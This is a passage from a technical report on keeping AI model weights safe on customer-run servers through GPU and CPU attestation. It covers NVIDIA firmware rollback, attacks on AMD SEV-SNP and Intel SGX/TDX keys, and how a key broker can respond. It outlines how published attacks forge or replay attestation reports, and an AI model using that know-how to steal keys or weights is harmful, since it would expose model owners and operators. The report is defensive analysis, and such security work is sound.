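| B added | A and B | 64 / 0 | 64 | Yes |
| After three batches | A and B | 40 / 24 | 64 | Yes |
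| After three batches, A removed too early | B | 40 / 24 | 24 | No |
| After eight batches | A and B | 0 / 64 | 64 | Yes |
| A removed | B | 0 / 64 | 64 | No |

If the bank started updating the firmware before the provider had added version B to the policy, the broker would reject the first eight servers when they came back online.

Removing version A after three batches locks out 40 healthy servers, but the mistake may go unnoticed until they restart, because servers that already have the key keep running. After a power cut, only 24 of the 64 would return to service. With WCM's ten-minute renewals, and the GPU checks repeated at each renewal, the 40 servers would stop within 10 minutes 30 seconds even without a power cut.

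If version A stays in the policy, an administrator at the bank could roll an updated server back to A, restart it and exploit the flaw once the weights were in memory. The measurements would still match A's reference file. Gu and colleagues list an attacker who replaces the VBIOS among the threats NVIDIA's design must withstand. Even with all 64 servers updated, the attack remains possible until the provider removes A from the policy or NVIDIA revokes the certificate on A's reference file.

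Removing A too early interrupts the service until the bank finishes the update, but removing it too late may let attackers steal the weights, which cannot be undone. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the provider may prefer to remove A immediately and accept the outage. For a less urgent fix, it can limit the exposure by setting a deadline. Updating all eight batches takes four hours if the bank runs them back to back at 30 minutes each. If it updates one batch per night, the policy accepts A for more than a week.

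A server that is away for repair during the update shouldn't delay stage 4, because it doesn't need the data key to install new firmware and the bank can update it when it returns. The key-release authority also has to prevent anyone from restoring the old policy. NVIDIA's threat model excludes a compromised key-release administrator, who could put version A back on the list.

The bank, too, may be unable to go back to the old firmware. On HGX boards, which hold several GPUs, NVIDIA doesn't support a return to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier once a user of confidential mode has 1.8.0 or later, according to the compatibility matrix. If the new firmware crashes under heavy load, the bank may have to wait for another release, which is a good reason to make the first batch small and run it for a while.

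Firmware versions can also differ within a single server. NVIDIA publishes one set of reference values for a pair of NVSwitches, the chips that connect the GPUs, and notes that the two may briefly run different firmware during an update. The bank should finish updating every component of a server before it requests the key.

### Losing contact with the status service

A system *fails closed* if it refuses access whenever it can't complete a check. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires this of any system that follows the design. The verifier checks evidence against *collateral*, such as certificates and revocation data. In NVIDIA's acceptance tests, attestation should fail before key release if collateral is missing or out of date. The broker must therefore withhold the key if the verifier can't reach the OCSP service, even though the GPU is probably fine. Otherwise an administrator could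 get a revoked GPU accepted by blocking the connection to NVIDIA.

Failing closed makes each restart depend on NVIDIA's services. An outage doesn't affect servers that already have the key, but if it coincides with a power cut, all 64 servers stay down until the services return. Using another company's verifier may not remove the dependence. According to *Chapter 1. Discover*, by the software company Red Hat, both Red Hat and Intel's attestation service send GPU evidence to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. A verifier on the bank's own premises still needs reference files and certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA announced that these services would require an API key (a password for software) from August 15, 2025, so an expired account could have the same effect as an outage.

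The bank's own key broker can fail too. NVIDIA's Kubernetes template describes running redundant copies of Trustee, the broker software, as the operator's choice and outside the general release. An operator who follows the template exactly may end up with a single broker that every restart depends on.

For sites without an internet connection, NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, which stores reference files and OCSP answers on the customer's premises (*Customer-Managed Attestation*). Storing answers delays revocation. Suppose a site refreshes its answers every hour and accepts each one for 24 hours after NVIDIA signed it. The site can then keep checking GPUs through an outage of up to 23 hours, and a revocation normally reaches it within an hour. But an administrator who blocks the refreshes can keep a revoked GPU acceptable for up to 24 hours. The random number in the query can't prevent this,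 because an answer that NVIDIA signed yesterday can't contain a number that the verifier chose today.

### Logs and emergency repairs

Operators have to diagnose failures without seeing the weights or the users' data. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* recommends logging each attestation and key-release decision with the virtual machine's identity, the image version, the measurement, the policy version, the time and the reason for any failure. It excludes prompts, responses, weights and keys from the logs.

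Knowing why attestation failed is especially useful during an update, because servers still running version A after the provider has removed it would fail, as would servers with tampered firmware. The operator needs to know whether the measurement, the collateral or the policy caused the refusal, and NVIDIA asks for error messages that identify the cause. Operators also need to test failures, since testing only approved servers wouldn't reveal a verifier that accepts everything. The appendices list failures to test, such as an altered image, expired collateral and a GPU outside confidential mode.

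NVIDIA allows emergency, or "break-glass", repairs. The platform operator may restart or replace a virtual machine to restore the service, but this doesn't give the operator the unencrypted key or a way to log in to the protected software. If the repair changes a measured component, for instance by installing a different driver, key release stops until somebody has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement. The bank may therefore need the model provider's approval in the middle of the night, and would do well to agree on a response time in its contract.

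### What outsiders could verify

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University examined the system because NVIDIA has published few technical details and keeps most of the software closed. They modified the open-source part of the driver to record its exchanges with an H100 GPU. This let them reconstruct the certificate chain, the status queries and the comparison with reference values, because those steps run in software that outsiders can inspect.

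They also tested the barrier meant to keep the host out of the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations that govern how the GPU operates. They read about 4.2 million register positions with confidential mode on. Of these, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042, or about 0.02%, returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what these positions do, so the researchers couldn't determine whether exposing them is dangerous, and they asked NVIDIA to explain.

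Some of the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU was also less private than the researchers expected. The contents of commands were encrypted, but the headers were not, and these can reveal what kind of command the GPU is executing. A later version of the work, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), adds that an attacker could alter some of these header fields to reorder, repeat or drop commands. None of the leaks the researchers list exposes weights or keys. However, they couldn't assess the route AI programs use to send most of their data to the GPU, because it runs through NVIDIA's closed CUDA software. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

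The part of the GPU that produces the attestation report is also closed. According to NVIDIA's patents, a security processor called SEC2 produces the report, but an NVIDIA presentation names a different processor. The researchers think the difference doesn't matter to users, since both processors are inside the trusted area. But in 2025 they couldn't establish how NVIDIA installs or updates SEC2's firmware. If SEC2 does sign the reports, a flaw in it could make any of them unreliable. Outsiders can't tell how NVIDIA would fix GPUs already in use or how a verifier would recognize the repaired ones.

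The two versions of the analysis also differ on how the GPU derives its attestation key. In the 2025 version, the GPU derives it from measurements of security settings fused into the chip, while in the 2026 version it combines the fused secret with firmware measurements. If the later account is right, changing that firmware gives the GPU a new attestation key. NVIDIA's list of verifier checks supports the later account, because one check compares a firmware identifier in the certificate with the one in the report.

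The experiments used one GPU at a time because the researchers' system didn't yet support confidential mode across several, but large models usually need several GPUs in each server. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, one implementation of the 2026 architecture was validated on RTX PRO 6000 GPUs from the newer Blackwell generation. The driver code suggests that Blackwell GPUs can start some of their security processors in a different order, so some of the H100 results may not apply to them.

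## Firmware rollback on AMD's encrypted virtual machines

NVIDIA's design relies on the server's main processor to guard the data key and the decrypted weights until they reach the GPU. AMD's EPYC server processors do this with a TEE called Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which AMD introduced in 2016. SEV encrypts the memory of each virtual machine with a separate key so that the server's operator can't read it. A small processor on the same chip, now called the AMD Secure Processor, manages these keys and signs the attestations. It runs its own firmware, and an attacker who controls that firmware can defeat SEV. AMD has redesigned SEV's attestation key once to deal with rollback, and researchers have attacked both designs.

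### A patch that did not restore trust

In the original SEV, each chip had a single attestation key, the Chip Endorsement Key (CEK). The chip derived it from a secret stored in fuses, which a manufacturer can program only once. The key stayed the same for the life of the chip, whatever firmware the chip ran.

Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, studied the first generation of EPYC processors, code-named Naples. They found a flaw in the firmware's signature checks that let them run their own code on the Secure Processor. AMD had already fixed the flaw in newer firmware, but the chip still accepted older signed versions, so the researchers could reinstall a vulnerable version on an updated machine. They recovered the chip endorsement keys (CEKs) of three processors. As proof, they signed their paper's title with one of these keys, and anyone can check the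 signature against AMD's certificate.

Someone with a CEK from any SEV chip could pass off an ordinary server as one protected by SEV. In the bank example, the key broker would send the data key to a machine whose memory the administrators could read. A CEK also let an attacker pose as the destination when a cloud provider moved a running virtual machine between servers, even if the original server had fully patched firmware. In another attack, which didn't need a CEK, the researchers installed modified firmware that ignored the customer's ban on debugging and gave the host a readable copy of the virtual machine's memory.

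Customers could require a minimum version of SEV's programming interface, but this didn't protect them from old firmware, because the firmware reported the version itself and an attacker who had modified it could make it report any number. AMD told Buhren and colleagues that it could block old versions by using fuses to retire the key that verifies firmware. The researchers examined ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done so. Retiring that key would still have left every stolen CEK valid for the life of its chip.

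The researchers proposed deriving the attestation key from the chip's secret and the firmware's version numbers. Each version would have its own key and certificate, so an attacker who stole a key through old firmware could not use it to impersonate new firmware.

### A different key for each firmware version

AMD adopted a similar scheme in SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging), a later form of SEV introduced with the third EPYC generation, Milan. SEV-SNP signs attestations with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which depends on the chip's secret and the security version numbers of its firmware. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) worked out how the chip derives the VCEK in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*.

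For a single piece of firmware, and slightly simplified, let *s*(*v*) be the secret for version *v* and *H* a hash function (AMD uses SHA-384). The chip starts with *s*(255), the secret for the highest possible version, and obtains the others by repeated hashing:

*s*(*v*) = *H*(*s*(*v* + 1))

Reaching version 5 takes 250 hashes, and each older version takes one more:

*s*(4) = *H*(*s*(5))

*s*(3) = *H*(*s*(4)) = *H*(*H*(*s*(5)))

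The boot ROM, code that the manufacturer builds permanently into the chip, reads the version number from the signed header of the firmware it is about to start. It hashes down to that version and passes only the result to that firmware. Firmware at version 4 can compute *s*(3) by hashing once more, but it can't compute *s*(5) because that would mean running the hash function backwards, which is infeasible. The chip then derives the attestation key from the secret.

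| Firmware on the machine | Secrets it can compute (versions 3 to 5) | Versions it can validly report | Can it satisfy a verifier that demands version 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | *s*(5), *s*(4), *s*(3) | 5, 4, 3 | Yes |
| 4 | *s*(4), *s*(3) | 4, 3 | No |
| 3 | *s*(3) | 3 | No |

An administrator at the bank might roll a server back from version 5 to version 4 to exploit a flaw that version 5 fixed. An unaltered report from this server would give version 4, which is below the verifier's minimum. The administrator could use the flaw to change the number in the report to 5, but would still have to sign it with the version 4 key. The verifier checks the signature against the chip's version 5 certificate, which contains a different public key, so the check fails. A genuine report saved from when the server ran version 5 also fails, because it lacks the broker's new challenge.

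With this design, a patch can restore trust even after attackers steal a secret. If they steal *s*(4), they can forge reports for version 4 and below, but not for version 5. NVIDIA's verifier detects old GPU firmware by comparing measurements with reference values, whereas on AMD's chips the signature also depends on the version.

AMD deliberately let newer firmware derive older keys. An operator can install version 5 on every server and keep reporting version 4 until customers' verifiers are ready for the change. A verifier that receives a report for version 4 therefore can't tell whether the machine has already moved to version 5. This uncertainty is harmless because the firmware can't report a version higher than the installed one, so the machine is running at least version 4.

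### Four version numbers and their certificates

A Milan report contains four version numbers, one each for the boot loader, a component that AMD labels TEE, the SNP firmware and the processor's microcode. Each component has its own chain of hashes. The ROM hashes down the boot loader's chain to the boot loader's version, then adds eight zero bytes to the result and hashes it again to get the top of the next chain.

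Because the chains follow one another, someone who controls an old boot loader holds the top of every later chain and can produce a valid signature for an old boot loader combined with any SNP and microcode versions, including ones AMD hasn't released. Buhren and Krachenfels don't consider this a vulnerability, since the report still shows the old boot loader. But a verifier that checks only the SNP number would miss the old boot loader, so a release policy needs a minimum version for every component.

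A verification library documented on pkg.go.dev includes a function that compares two sets of versions component by component. Comparing each set as one long number could let a high microcode number outweigh a low boot loader number.

The verifier also needs a certificate for the exact combination of versions. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), AMD's key server creates each certificate on request from the chip's identifier and the version numbers. If each of the bank's 64 servers has one processor, a firmware update requires 64 new certificates. AMD says customers may fetch certificates in advance, even for versions above the current release. But the same document lists an error for version numbers above the latest, so the bank should test whether it can fetch certificates for future versions before relying on this.

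A VCEK certificate lasts seven years. The certificate for firmware version 4 remains valid after AMD releases version 5, so a verifier can reject the older firmware only by enforcing a minimum version.

AMD's certificate revocation list seems unable to single out one chip. The list uses a standard format that identifies certificates by serial number, but every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero. To revoke a single chip, a developer would have to block the chip's identifier in its own release policy, as it would for a stolen GPU.

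### Attacking the code that sets the version

The hash chain works only if the boot ROM starts genuine firmware with a correct version number. Buhren and Krachenfels broke this condition by briefly lowering the chip's supply voltage during a signature check, which made the ROM accept their own signing key. Their equipment cost about $42. The attack succeeded on three processors from successive generations, the EPYC 7281, 7272 and 72F3. After tuning, the average time to success ranged from 13.5 minutes on the oldest chip to 46.5 minutes on the newest.

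The researchers could now sign their own firmware and give it any version number, so they chose 255. Because 255 is the top of the chain, the ROM released the secrets without hashing them first. The researchers used these secrets to compute valid attestation keys for every possible combination of versions on their Milan chip.

A verifier that requires version 5 can't detect this attack, because the attacker signs with the real version 5 key. Raising the minimum to 6 doesn't help, since the attacker can compute the version 6 key too. As with a leaked GPU identity key, no update can repair the chip.

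The version number is a label in the firmware's header, and only AMD's signature connects it to the code. Buhren and Krachenfels therefore suggested deriving the key from a hash of the firmware itself, so that attackers who ran their own code would get a key that matched only that code. However, every harmless update would then change the key, and operators could no longer report an older version during a transition. AMD's 2025 specification still uses version numbers.

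SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks of this kind, but an attacker needs physical access to only one AMD chip, which could be bought for the purpose. The attacker can then use that chip's keys to sign false reports about a server anywhere. A broker could guard against this by accepting only reports with the chip identifiers of the bank's 64 servers, but the bank's staff could still open one of those servers and extract its keys.

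### EntrySign and the microcode fix

In February 2025 AMD disclosed a flaw that Google researchers had found in how its processors verify microcode, the internal instructions that control how a processor carries out ordinary ones. AMD issues microcode updates to correct faults, and the processor is supposed to load only updates that AMD has signed. The flaw, known as EntrySign, let someone with administrator rights on a server load altered microcode without physical access. According to *EntrySign* (spq, 2025), a talk by a Google security engineer, the flaw affects all AMD processors from Zen to Zen 5, which covers the first to the fifth EPYC generation.

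A digital signature normally covers a hash of the file. AMD computed this hash with a function called CMAC, according to an extract from Google's disclosure on a mailing list run by Openwall (2025). CMAC uses a secret key, and anyone who knows that key can construct a second file with the same hash. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's discovery that the key in an old Zen 1 processor was an example key from a NIST publication.

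AMD warned in its EntrySign bulletin that altered microcode could expose or corrupt the contents of a confidential virtual machine. It didn't report any leak of the secrets used to derive the VCEK, so AMD could still use version numbers to tell patched machines from unpatched ones.

AMD released new microcode for the first four EPYC generations to server manufacturers in December 2024. Google published details and tools on March 5, 2025, but AMD didn't add Zen 5 to its bulletin until April 7, with the server update due that month. Owners of the newest servers may therefore have gone several weeks without a fix. According to Ubuntu's page *EntrySign* (2026), a complete fix requires a BIOS update from the server's manufacturer, so an operating system update alone isn't enough.

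On Milan and Genoa (the fourth generation), a remote verifier can recognize the fix by the SNP firmware's version number, which is 24 for Milan and 23 for Genoa (0x18 and 0x17 in AMD's bulletin). The new SNP firmware lets the machine attest that the mitigation is in place but, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161*, doesn't repair the microcode flaw.

For the bank's Milan servers, the key broker would therefore require an SNP version of at least 24 and check the signature against the certificate for the reported versions. It should also require a boot loader version without known flaws, since someone who controls an old boot loader can sign a report that falsely gives the SNP version as 24. The broker should make these checks itself because altered microcode might interfere with a check that runs on the affected processor, although AMD says a virtual machine can verify the fix from its own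 attestation report.

This method doesn't work for the first two EPYC generations, Naples and Rome. They lack SEV-SNP, so their attestation key doesn't change with the firmware. AMD's bulletin gives a minimum microcode version for them but no version number that a remote verifier could find in an SNP report.

### Extracting Milan's root secret with software

The voltage attack on Milan required physical access to the chip. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained the same root secret with software alone. They began with a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, with few details, in how Milan's boot ROM decrypts firmware. AMD can't change the ROM, and Milan doesn't prevent an operator from reinstalling an old boot loader, so the flaw remains exploitable.

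AMD had responded in 2021 by ending its use of encrypted firmware on Milan and raising the boot loader's version number. Shen and Qin found that this worked and that the hash chain behaved as AMD had designed it to. They could run their own code on the Secure Processor, but the ROM gave that code only the secrets for the lowest boot loader version, so a verifier that required an updated boot loader would still have rejected their reports.

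Shen and Qin then found a weakness in the protection of the fuses. Milan prevents firmware from reading the root secret after startup, but not from programming more of the fuses. By exploiting this, they recovered the root secret on an EPYC 7413 and could forge reports for any firmware version, including versions that don't exist yet. The attacker needs full control of the server's software and the ability to replace its firmware. A malicious cloud administrator has both, and SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand this kind of attacker.

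AMD replied in April 2026 that it didn't believe any action was necessary, because the attack depended on a previously disclosed flaw. That is a weak reason, since the 2021 flaw was tolerable for SEV-SNP users only because the version numbers limited its effects, and the fuse attack removes that limit.

Some clouds sign attestations with a different key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key, which AMD supplies through the cloud provider. Shen and Qin explain that this key reaches the processor over a channel secured with the VCEK, so its security depends on the same root secret.

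The fourth and fifth EPYC generations check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first part of the attack. Shen and Qin demonstrated the second part only on Milan. For future chips, they recommend hardware write protection for the fuses that hold the root secret.

Shen also reported a separate way to run code on the Secure Processor. AMD says in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) that the attack requires physical access and falls outside SEV-SNP's threat model, but it provides fixes for Milan and later generations. The bulletin lists a single bit in the attestation report's platform information as the sign of the fix. On Milan, AMD didn't raise the boot loader's version number.

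A bit in the report is weaker evidence of a patch than a higher version number. Patched and unpatched boot loaders with the same version number receive the same secrets, so an attacker who controlled the unpatched one could set the bit and sign the report with a valid key. The original SEV had the same problem because its firmware version was only a field in the report, and every version signed with the same key.

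### Deciding which processors to accept

Version-bound keys prevent an attacker who has compromised only older firmware from signing a valid report for a newer version, as long as the chip's root secret remains secret. A developer can therefore exclude firmware with a known flaw by raising the minimum version they accept, but this depends on AMD raising the version number with each security fix.

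The guarantee doesn't cover flaws that AMD hasn't fixed yet. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed one in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. It let a malicious host use software alone to read and change a virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. Version numbers also don't prevent physical attacks such as tapping the memory bus, which researchers have used to extract attestation keys from Intel processors.

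For Milan, a developer can no longer assume that the root secret is safe from whoever runs the server, and requiring a minimum firmware version does not fix that. AMD has a separate root certificate for each product line, except that Siena shares Genoa's. A broker could therefore stop accepting Milan's root certificate and still accept those for Genoa and Turin, the fifth generation.

If the bank's 64 servers used Milan processors, this policy would cut off all of them, including any that nobody had attacked. The broker couldn't make exceptions based on attestation reports, because a report forged with a stolen root secret has a valid signature, just as a genuine one does. The bank would have to replace the processors, or the developer would have to trust the bank's administrators not to use the attack.

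## Attestation keys extracted from hardware in 2025

Someone who can open the server would still be a threat even if Milan processors were replaced. By the end of October 2025, two research teams had published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, on the connection between a server's processor and its memory modules. In each, the attacker places an *interposer*, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module. On Intel servers, these attacks can expose the attestation key.

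Intel has two TEEs for servers. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects a single program, called an enclave, and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine, as AMD's SEV-SNP does. Both depend on the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which is unique to each machine and certified by Intel. The PCK signs the machine's attestation key, which signs the reports.

| Attack | Memory type and processors | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
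|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4; third-generation Intel Xeon | about $1,000 | an SGX machine's attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4; third-generation Intel Xeon, AMD processors with SEV-SNP | about $50 | access to protected memory, including the power to change it |
| TEE.fail | DDR5; recent Intel Xeon, AMD Zen 5 | under $1,000 | the PCK on Intel; a program's signing key on AMD |

The costs of the two DDR4 attacks come from Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, took 45 minutes to extract a key, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Intel acknowledges that attackers can use either method to obtain SGX attestation keys.

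Most of the WireTap team then extended the work to DDR5, the memory in current servers. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the resulting attack, TEE.fail, which the team tested on fifth-generation Xeon and Zen 5 processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists the fourth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, but the team built its own from second-hand parts that a hobbyist could buy. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which an administrator at the bank would have.

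On AMD processors, TEE.fail extracted a signing key from a cryptographic library running inside a confidential virtual machine, but not the processor's own attestation key. The attack worked even though the processor had a newer feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software. This is still a concern for weights because the data key also passes through the virtual machine's memory.

Both TEE.fail results depend on servers always encrypting the same data in the same memory location to the same ciphertext, which lets an observer recognize a repeated value. Chuang and colleagues explain that SGX on personal computers had stronger encryption but covered only 512 MB of memory, and that Intel gave up some of this protection to cover up to 1 TB. Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the encryption on existing processors.

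### Why a forged report passes

A verifier's signature check has three inputs:

*Verify*(public key, report, signature) = valid or invalid

The result of verifying a signature doesn't depend on where the private key was used, so a signature made on a thief's laptop is as valid as one made by the processor.

Suppose a thief has the PCK of a genuine Intel server and wants the bank's data key. The thief creates an attestation key, signs it with the PCK and asks the broker for a challenge. The thief then writes a report containing the challenge, the approved measurement, the latest version numbers and the thief's own transport key. The certificates lead back to Intel's root, the revocation list doesn't include the PCK, and every value matches the policy. The broker therefore encrypts the data key so that only the thief can read it. WCM's signed transport key prevents relaying only if a genuine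 TEE generated it.

In the TEE.fail attack, Chuang and colleagues extracted the PCK from a machine that Intel's attestation system rated "UpToDate", which means fully trusted, so a stricter version policy would not have helped.

The researchers didn't extract a key from any GPU, but they confirmed that an attacker who forges the processor's evidence can pass NVIDIA's attestation with a report from another computer's GPU. They used this method to run two applications, one of them an interface to a language model, without any TEE protection. Revoking the GPU's certificate would achieve little, because the attacker could use a report from another GPU.

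The broker therefore needs evidence from outside the report to learn of the theft. A researcher might tell the manufacturer, a technician might find an interposer, or the broker's logs might show one machine in two places. A thief who removes the equipment and uses the key only once may leave no such evidence.

### Intel's recovery process

Intel's procedure for restoring trust after a flaw becomes known is called *TCB recovery*. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software on which a TEE's security depends. Intel fixes the flaw in new microcode or firmware and raises the security version number. Server manufacturers add the fix to their own updates, and owners install them. Because Intel, like AMD, ties the PCK to the version numbers, the updated processor derives a new key, and Intel issues a new certificate for it. Intel also publishes a new signed list of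 acceptable versions. A verifier with that list reports any machine on an older version as out of date, and the developer's policy determines whether that machine still gets the data key.

This order makes some delay unavoidable, because Intel would lock out healthy servers if it raised the minimum before server manufacturers released the update. As with the GPU firmware update, attackers can exploit the flaw for as long as the old version is still accepted.

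*SoK: SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a study from the early 2020s by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, examines the consequences of such delays for two products that relied on SGX. One was Secret Network, a blockchain that processes private data in enclaves, and the other was PowerDVD, which plays copy-protected discs. According to the summary on the project's website, neither vendor could meet its original security goals. The researchers thought the likely causes were Intel's long update timelines and the amount of manual work in each update. A vendor had to choose between shutting out customers who had not updated and continuing to trust machines that attackers could exploit.

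Secret Network is the closer parallel to model weights because all its validators (the machines that process transactions) share one master key. In the TEE.fail work, Chuang and colleagues obtained that key by attacking a single node's enclave. The bank's 64 servers also share a data key, so the key is only as safe as the least protected server.

In a conference talk, van Schaik and colleagues advised developers to assume that SGX would break again and to plan for the next recovery. They also called for TEEs with faster, automatic updates. A more recent case suggests that this is still good advice. Tom's Hardware reports that ETH Zurich researchers told AMD about Fabricked, the software attack on its encrypted virtual machines, in August 2025, but that the public disclosure came only in April 2026. Customers therefore had to wait eight months before they could read about the flaw and decide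 what minimum version to require. AMD's advisory included firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4 as well as Zen 5, where the researchers had confirmed the attack.

In September 2026, *Mior* (2026) described a second way to corrupt the routing of data inside AMD's processors using software alone. The attack gives a malicious host the same power over memory and attestation reports as Fabricked. A developer who had just excluded firmware vulnerable to Fabricked would have had to check servers again for a different flaw.

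A TCB recovery can fix flaws in firmware but not the weakness in memory encryption that TEE.fail exploits, so a server can remain vulnerable even with every update installed.

### Responses to a stolen key

A developer can revoke the affected device, raise the minimum version, accept only registered machines, or have the broker refuse any machine identity that is already in use. The table compares how well each measure keeps the data key from an attacker with physical access.

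| Response | Thief extracts a key from a chip bought elsewhere | Technician copies a key from one of the bank's servers | Bank attacks its own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the device | Until the thief attacks another chip | Until the technician attacks another server | Until the bank attacks another server |
| Raise the minimum version | Until the thief updates the chip and attacks it again | Until the technician attacks an updated server | Until the bank attacks an updated server |
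| Accept only registered machines | Yes | No | No |
| Refuse an identity already in use | No | Yes, while the real server is running | No |

Revocation is the most precise response, but it requires somebody to know which device leaked its key. It also doesn't make the next attack harder, because the attacker can reuse the equipment. WireTap takes 45 minutes per key, so an attacker could extract the keys of 64 vulnerable servers in 48 hours, not counting the time to fit the interposer.

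Raising the minimum version invalidates a stolen key, as on AMD's chips, but after a physical attack the protection lasts only until the attacker installs the update and extracts the new key. In 2024, KU Leuven's researchers published BadRAM, which broke AMD's protection with $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, but KU Leuven says Battering RAM showed that the underlying hardware was still exposed. A developer could instead stop accepting a whole generation of processors. This would make sense for Milan, but TEE.fail affects nearly all server TEEs on the market, so rejecting every affected processor would leave few or no alternatives.

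Registration is more useful because it excludes machines bought elsewhere, as does the list of AMD chip identifiers described earlier. Intel recommends a similar approach and notes that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the platform certificates they hold. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have begun to adopt such lists or to check that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre.

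A registered identity doesn't prove where a machine is, because anyone who extracts the key can use that identity in another building. Evidence of location has to come from another source, such as a cloud company's confirmation that it hosts the machine. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told a reporter, "We don't know where the hardware is," according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

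The network connection is not reliable evidence of identity either. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted internet connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. The broker should therefore check the registered identity in the same signed report that contains the transport key.

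### Detecting one identity in two places

WCM's renewals would help a broker detect a copied identity. Suppose a technician copies the PCK of server 17 and requests the data key from home while the real server 17 is running. If the broker treats this as a restart and cancels the earlier permission, the real server will try to renew within 10 minutes, and the broker will detect two machines claiming one identity. The developer will then know which device to revoke, but it may be too late to save the weights. The technician already has the data key and, with a copy of the encrypted files, can decrypt the model in 200 seconds at the decryption speed assumed earlier.

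A safer rule is for the broker to refuse a second release until the first permission has expired. The technician then gets no key while server 17 is running, but a server that crashes just after a renewal has to wait about 10 minutes for a new one. The bank can defeat this rule by switching off server 17, waiting for its permission to expire and using the stolen PCK to make the request from another machine. The broker cannot distinguish this request from one made after an ordinary restart.

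The broker also needs a limit on how many copies of the runtime each processor may run. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) examines attacks in which someone runs extra copies of an enclave without needing a stolen device key, and warns that a monotonic counter doesn't prevent them. A trusted third party could track the copies, but most applications don't have one. In WCM, the broker can fill this role if it limits the number of running copies and not just the number of machines.

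If two developers used separate brokers, each broker would see only the identities presented to it, so a thief could present server 17's identity to the second without creating a duplicate at the first. The processor's manufacturer might not notice either, because verifiers can check reports against stored certificates without contacting it.

### False reports from a genuine processor

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can forge an attestation without extracting a key. The attack uses an interposer with $159 of parts that an attacker can install in minutes. The interposer drops some writes to memory, which is a form of rollback inside the running machine. The processor goes on using the old data because it still decrypts correctly and the processor has no way to check that it is current.

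On a server with TDX, the researchers started an altered virtual machine and replaced its recorded measurement with one from an approved machine. The processor then signed the false measurement with its real key. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited.

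Registration and duplicate detection both fail against DDRop, because the request comes from a registered machine whose identity appears only once. Someone would have to find the interposer while the attack is under way, because the attacker can remove it after receiving the data key.

Intel's cryptographic integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, gives partial protection. Intel suggested it after Battering RAM as an additional defence against such attacks. The mode also prevents attackers from using DDRop to tamper with other customers' virtual machines, but it doesn't prevent them from forging the measurement of their own. A developer should probably still require the mode where it is available, although it would not stop the bank from presenting an altered serving image as the approved one.

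### When the customer owns the building

Intel and AMD don't dispute these findings, but they say their protections don't cover physical attacks. Intel said it didn't plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, because it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. It took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD doesn't plan any mitigation. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop in 2026.

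The reply is consistent with what the companies had published, and it is reasonable for servers in a large commercial cloud, where the provider guards its buildings closely. But the provider itself could still attack the servers, and it is unclear whether a government could compel it to do so.

The reply is much less reassuring for WCM, because the bank owns the building, employs the technicians and decides who may open a server. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain projects, which use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, while the manufacturers rely on the operator for physical security. The researchers advise making sure that the cloud provider is trustworthy. For WCM this would mean trusting the bank, which the developer adopted attestation to avoid.

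TEEs still protect the weights from many attackers who can't fit an interposer, such as an intruder in another country who steals an administrator's password, or an administrator who works remotely. The developer can also make physical attacks harder by registering the processors before delivery, sealing the server cases and having its own staff inspect them. It could require a locked cage to which the bank has no key, or put the servers in a data centre run by a third party. These measures should deter a dishonest employee, whom the bank also has its own reasons to stop. A customer willing to break the contract can cut the seals and open the cage, so the developer has to decide whether to send such a customer the weights.

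## Moving protected workloads and weights between machines and sites

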